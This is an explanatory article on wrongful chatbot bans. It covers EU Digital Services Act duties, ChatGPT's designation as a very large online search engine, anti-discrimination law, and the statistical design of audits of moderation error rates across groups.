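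Appeals don't help people who don't know how to file one. A company could review every ban before it takes effect, but reviewing the 11.4 million bans Anthropic made in the first half of 2026 at two minutes each would have taken 380,000 hours, or about 390 people working full-time for six months. Many of those accounts may have belonged to spammers. Limiting review to established paying customers would reduce the work, but would give the least protection to people who can't afford a subscription. Reviewing a random sample of all bans would also take less work and could reveal a faulty mass ban. The company could then reopen related cases, including appeals it had rejected.

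### What EU law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act makes some of these remedies legal duties, depending on the type of service. The text published by the Council of the EU distinguishes three types. Intermediary services are a broad category that includes search engines, hosting services store information for users, and online platforms also spread that information to the public.

| Duty | Services it covers |
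|---|---|
| Enforce rules diligently, objectively and proportionately | All intermediary services |
| Publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of automated moderation | All intermediary services except small firms |
| Give specific reasons for suspending an account | Hosting services |
| Offer a free complaints system that is not solely automated | Online platforms except small firms |
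| Cooperate with outside dispute settlement | Online platforms except small firms |
| Assess risks to society, undergo yearly audits and give data to approved researchers | Very large platforms and search engines |

A hosting service must give its reasons no later than the day a suspension takes effect. It must state the facts it relied on, any use of automation, the rule it applied and how to challenge the decision. But this duty applies only when the company objects to information the user provided. It would probably cover a ban for a threatening message, but might not cover one for a suspicious payment card or a VPN.

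Platforms must accept complaints for at least six months after notifying the user of a decision, and must handle them without discrimination. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, but the Act does not require someone other than the original decision-maker. The user can also take the dispute to a certified outside body for free or for a small fee. That body normally has 90 days to decide, but its decision does not bind the company.

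Social media users have had uneven access to outside appeals bodies. TechBuzz Ireland's *Appeals Centre Europe’s First Transparency Report Shines Light on Social Media Mistakes* reports that the centre's eligible disputes rose by more than 500% between December 2024 and August 2025. More came from Poland than from France, which has a much larger population. The centre complained that most people did not know such bodies existed and that some platforms seemed to prefer that they didn't know.

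Private chats do not fit the platform category well, because ChatGPT does not normally share them with the public. OpenAI's developer forum and its catalogue of custom GPTs fit better. OpenAI says users can challenge "certain moderation decisions" under the Act's complaints rules, but it does not list which decisions about private chats qualify.

Language may be another obstacle. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* asks people to write in English and says the company will use translation tools for other languages and reply in English. The page is unclear about whether this applies to users or only to public authorities. If it applies to users, a banned user who reads only Polish would need help to understand the reply.

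### The designation of ChatGPT

On 31 August 2026 the EU designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, a category for search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. According to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties that come with the designation. OpenAI counted about 185.6 million monthly users of ChatGPT's search function in the EU over the six months to the end of September.

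How much of ChatGPT the designation covers is disputed. Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* quotes the Commission as calling ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine. *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* (Stan, 2026) cites a Politico report that the designation does not cover most conversations. On that reading, the new duties apply when a user asks ChatGPT to list the candidates in a local election, but may not apply when the user discusses whom to vote for.

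Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, read the law more broadly. They note that the decision does not appear to separate ChatGPT's functions, and that OpenAI must also assess risks from "related systems", which could include the chat function. On this reading, the assessment could cover a classifier that wrongly blocks chats in one dialect, even when those chats involve no web search. The Commission will have to settle the question through its supervision.

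OpenAI must assess risks to fundamental rights, including the right not to suffer discrimination. The Act also requires very large services to consider how their moderation systems and enforcement of their terms contribute to such risks. OpenAI could therefore have to examine error gaps, at least in search. Outside auditors will check its compliance every year, although Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part*, notes that companies choose their own auditors. Stan puts the maximum fine at 6% of global annual revenue.

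Designating ChatGPT as a search engine gives banned users fewer new rights than designating it as a platform would have. The duties on complaints and outside disputes apply to platforms, not search engines, as does the requirement that very large services break down their accuracy figures by official EU language. But calling ChatGPT a platform would also have had a drawback. Platforms have some legal protection because users supply the content, and Stan argues that the label would have implied that the model's replies were other people's material.

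The Act's clearest benefit for the study of bias is that approved researchers can request internal data to study these risks and judge whether OpenAI's countermeasures work. Vermeulen and Lemoine mention that the campaign group AlgorithmWatch is already using this route to investigate whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites.

Companies' published reports are unlikely to be enough to measure unequal enforcement. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) found data quality problems at all eight large social networks it checked after the EU introduced standard reporting templates. YouTube reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has about 18 million residents, and X took a median of 31 days to submit records of its moderation decisions to the EU's database. Outsiders also need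 to check how companies count their errors, since a company can miscount something as basic as its users.

The designation does not cover Claude. More generally, *From “Googling” to “Asking ChatGPT”* (Çetin, Stanusch and Faddoul, 2025) argues that there is a gap between the Digital Services Act, which focuses on content from users, and the EU's AI Act, which focuses on product safety before release. Enforcement against a chatbot's users fits neither law perfectly. In the UK, OpenAI accepts complaints from users who think its automated tools moderated content in a way that broke the company's own terms.

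### Whether anti-discrimination law covers a ban

Anti-discrimination law can apply to a chatbot ban, but the protection depends on the country and the trait. The EU's Race Equality Directive, which covers services offered to the public, forbids direct racial discrimination. It also forbids neutral practices that put an ethnic group at a particular disadvantage, unless the company can show that the practice is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. A company could therefore break the law unintentionally by using a classifier that repeatedly misreads an ethnic group's dialect.

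A separate EU directive covers sex discrimination in services. For discrimination based on religion, disability, age or sexual orientation, users depend more on national law, which often goes further. The race directive does not cover different treatment based on nationality, so it offers little help to someone banned for using Claude from an unsupported country. Britain's Equality Act covers services and a longer list of traits, and also forbids unjustified indirect discrimination.

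American federal law is narrower. An 1866 civil rights law bans racial discrimination in contracts, which could include a subscription, but the claimant must prove that the discrimination was intentional and that race made the difference, so a gap in error rates between racial groups would not be enough on its own. The federal law on public accommodations lists places such as hotels and restaurants, and courts have often declined to apply it to purely online services. Some states go further. California's civil rights law covers online businesses, but it also generally requires proof of intent.

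Under the EU's race directive, the company has to disprove discrimination once a claimant establishes facts that suggest it. For a chatbot ban, the most persuasive facts would be error rates by group, which only an audit is likely to produce. Political opinion often has no comparable protection, so a user who suspects political bias may have a weaker claim than one who suspects racial discrimination.

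### How to audit a live service

An auditor would first choose one rule, one stage of enforcement (blocked messages, flags or bans) and the groups to compare. The stage matters because a small gap at one stage can grow at the next. The auditor would then randomly sample flagged and unflagged chats from the same period, including chats from accounts the company has since closed.

For a comparison of false-flag rates, the usual formula for the number of permitted chats needed in each group is

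*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*f*₁(1 − *f*₁) + *f*₂(1 − *f*₂)] / (*f*₁ − *f*₂)²

Here *f*₁ and *f*₂ are the two false-flag rates. The 1.96 corresponds to 5% significance, so if the two rates were equal, an audit would report a difference only 5% of the time. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the chosen size. For rates of 0.1% and 0.2%, the bracket is 0.002995 and the squared difference is 0.000001, so *n* is about 23,500.

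| False-flag rates | Permitted chats needed per group |
|---|---|
| 0.1% and 0.3% | 7,800 |
| 0.1% and 0.2% | 23,500 |
| 0.1% and 0.15% | 78,400 |
| 0.1% and 0.12% | 431,000 |

With 23,500 permitted chats per group, the auditor would expect about 24 false flags in one group and 47 in the other. The ratio would be about 2, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 1.2 to 3.2. This would be good evidence of a gap but leave its size uncertain, so the auditor should publish the interval as well as the estimate.

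The formula treats every chat as independent, but one person's chats tend to resemble each other. If each user contributes 200 chats and the correlation between their outcomes is 0.01, the sample must be about three times as large. The auditor would then need roughly 70,000 chats from about 350 people in each group.

False flags can occur only among flagged chats, so an auditor doesn't have to read all of the chats to find them. If the company knows the relevant group for every chat, as it might for language, the auditor can use its total counts of chats and flags for each group. In the earlier example, group A had 17,541 flags in 9 million chats and group B had 2,948 in 1 million. Labelling 500 randomly chosen flags from each group would be enough to estimate false-flag rates of about 0.09–0.11% for A and 0.19–0.21% for B.

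Missed violations are much harder to find. If one chat in a thousand breaks the rule and the classifier catches 95% of violations, a random sample of 20,000 unflagged chats will contain only about one miss. The auditor can oversample chats that scored just below the threshold, then weight the results to correct for it. If the sample includes one in ten of those chats, each miss found among them counts as ten. The auditor also needs some low-scoring chats, because a classifier that works poorly in a language may give real threats very low scores. The auditor can check for this with less work by using test messages that have known answers and were written by native speakers.

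The people who label the chats should work independently of the company and should not see the classifier's decision, which might sway them. At least some of them must know the dialect, language or profession involved. They should apply the published rule and record the cases where its wording is unclear. If the results depend on how the auditor treats those cases, the audit should report both versions.

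Information about race, religion, health or sexual orientation is harder to obtain lawfully. EU data protection law generally requires explicit consent or another specific legal ground for using it. An auditor could invite users to answer a confidential survey and link their answers to enforcement records using coded IDs. But people who distrust the company may refuse, and banned users may never see the invitation unless the auditor contacts them separately.

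Guessing people's groups from their names or writing would avoid a survey, but it can raise the same legal problems and hide a real gap. If 20% of the people assigned to each of two groups belong to the other, actual false-flag rates of 0.1% and 0.2% would appear as 0.12% and 0.18%, so a twofold gap would look like a 1.5-fold one.

An auditor who finds a gap still has to look for its cause. Comparing only chats about drugs, for example, would help show whether the classifier treats similar questions differently or whether one group asks more questions on sensitive subjects. Publishing the planned comparisons in advance also helps, because an auditor who makes 20 independent comparisons at the 5% level has a 64% chance of finding at least one statistically significant gap even if no real gaps exist.

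### Privacy, evasion and missed violations

The most serious objection to such an audit is that strangers would read private conversations. Even with names removed, a chat about a rare illness or a family dispute can identify its author. The auditor could reduce this risk by having labellers work on the company's secure systems and by releasing only totals, omitting those for very small groups. Company staff may already read flagged chats, so labelling those adds less intrusion than opening unflagged ones. For unflagged chats, the auditor could rely more on volunteers and test messages, though the sample would be less representative.

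Companies may also fear that disclosure will help abusers. A false-flag rate of 0.1% gives a swindler almost no useful information, but he could use a table of the languages in which the classifier misses the most abuse to choose which one to write in. The company could give such results to regulators immediately and publish them after improving the classifier. Giving specific reasons for a ban carries a similar risk, since a spammer could use them to test new wording. The EU requirement to give reasons exempts deceptive high-volume commercial content. For other bans, a company can identify the rule and the conversation without disclosing the classifier's score or threshold.

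A more serious concern is that any remedy that clears more flags may also clear some real threats, and counts of wrongful bans leave out the people those threats harm. Before adopting a change, a company could run the old and new systems on the same labelled chats and compare, for each rule and group, how many false flags the change removes and how many more violations it misses. The company might accept missing 26 more spam messages to spare 999 people a false flag, but reject the same tradeoff for death threats.
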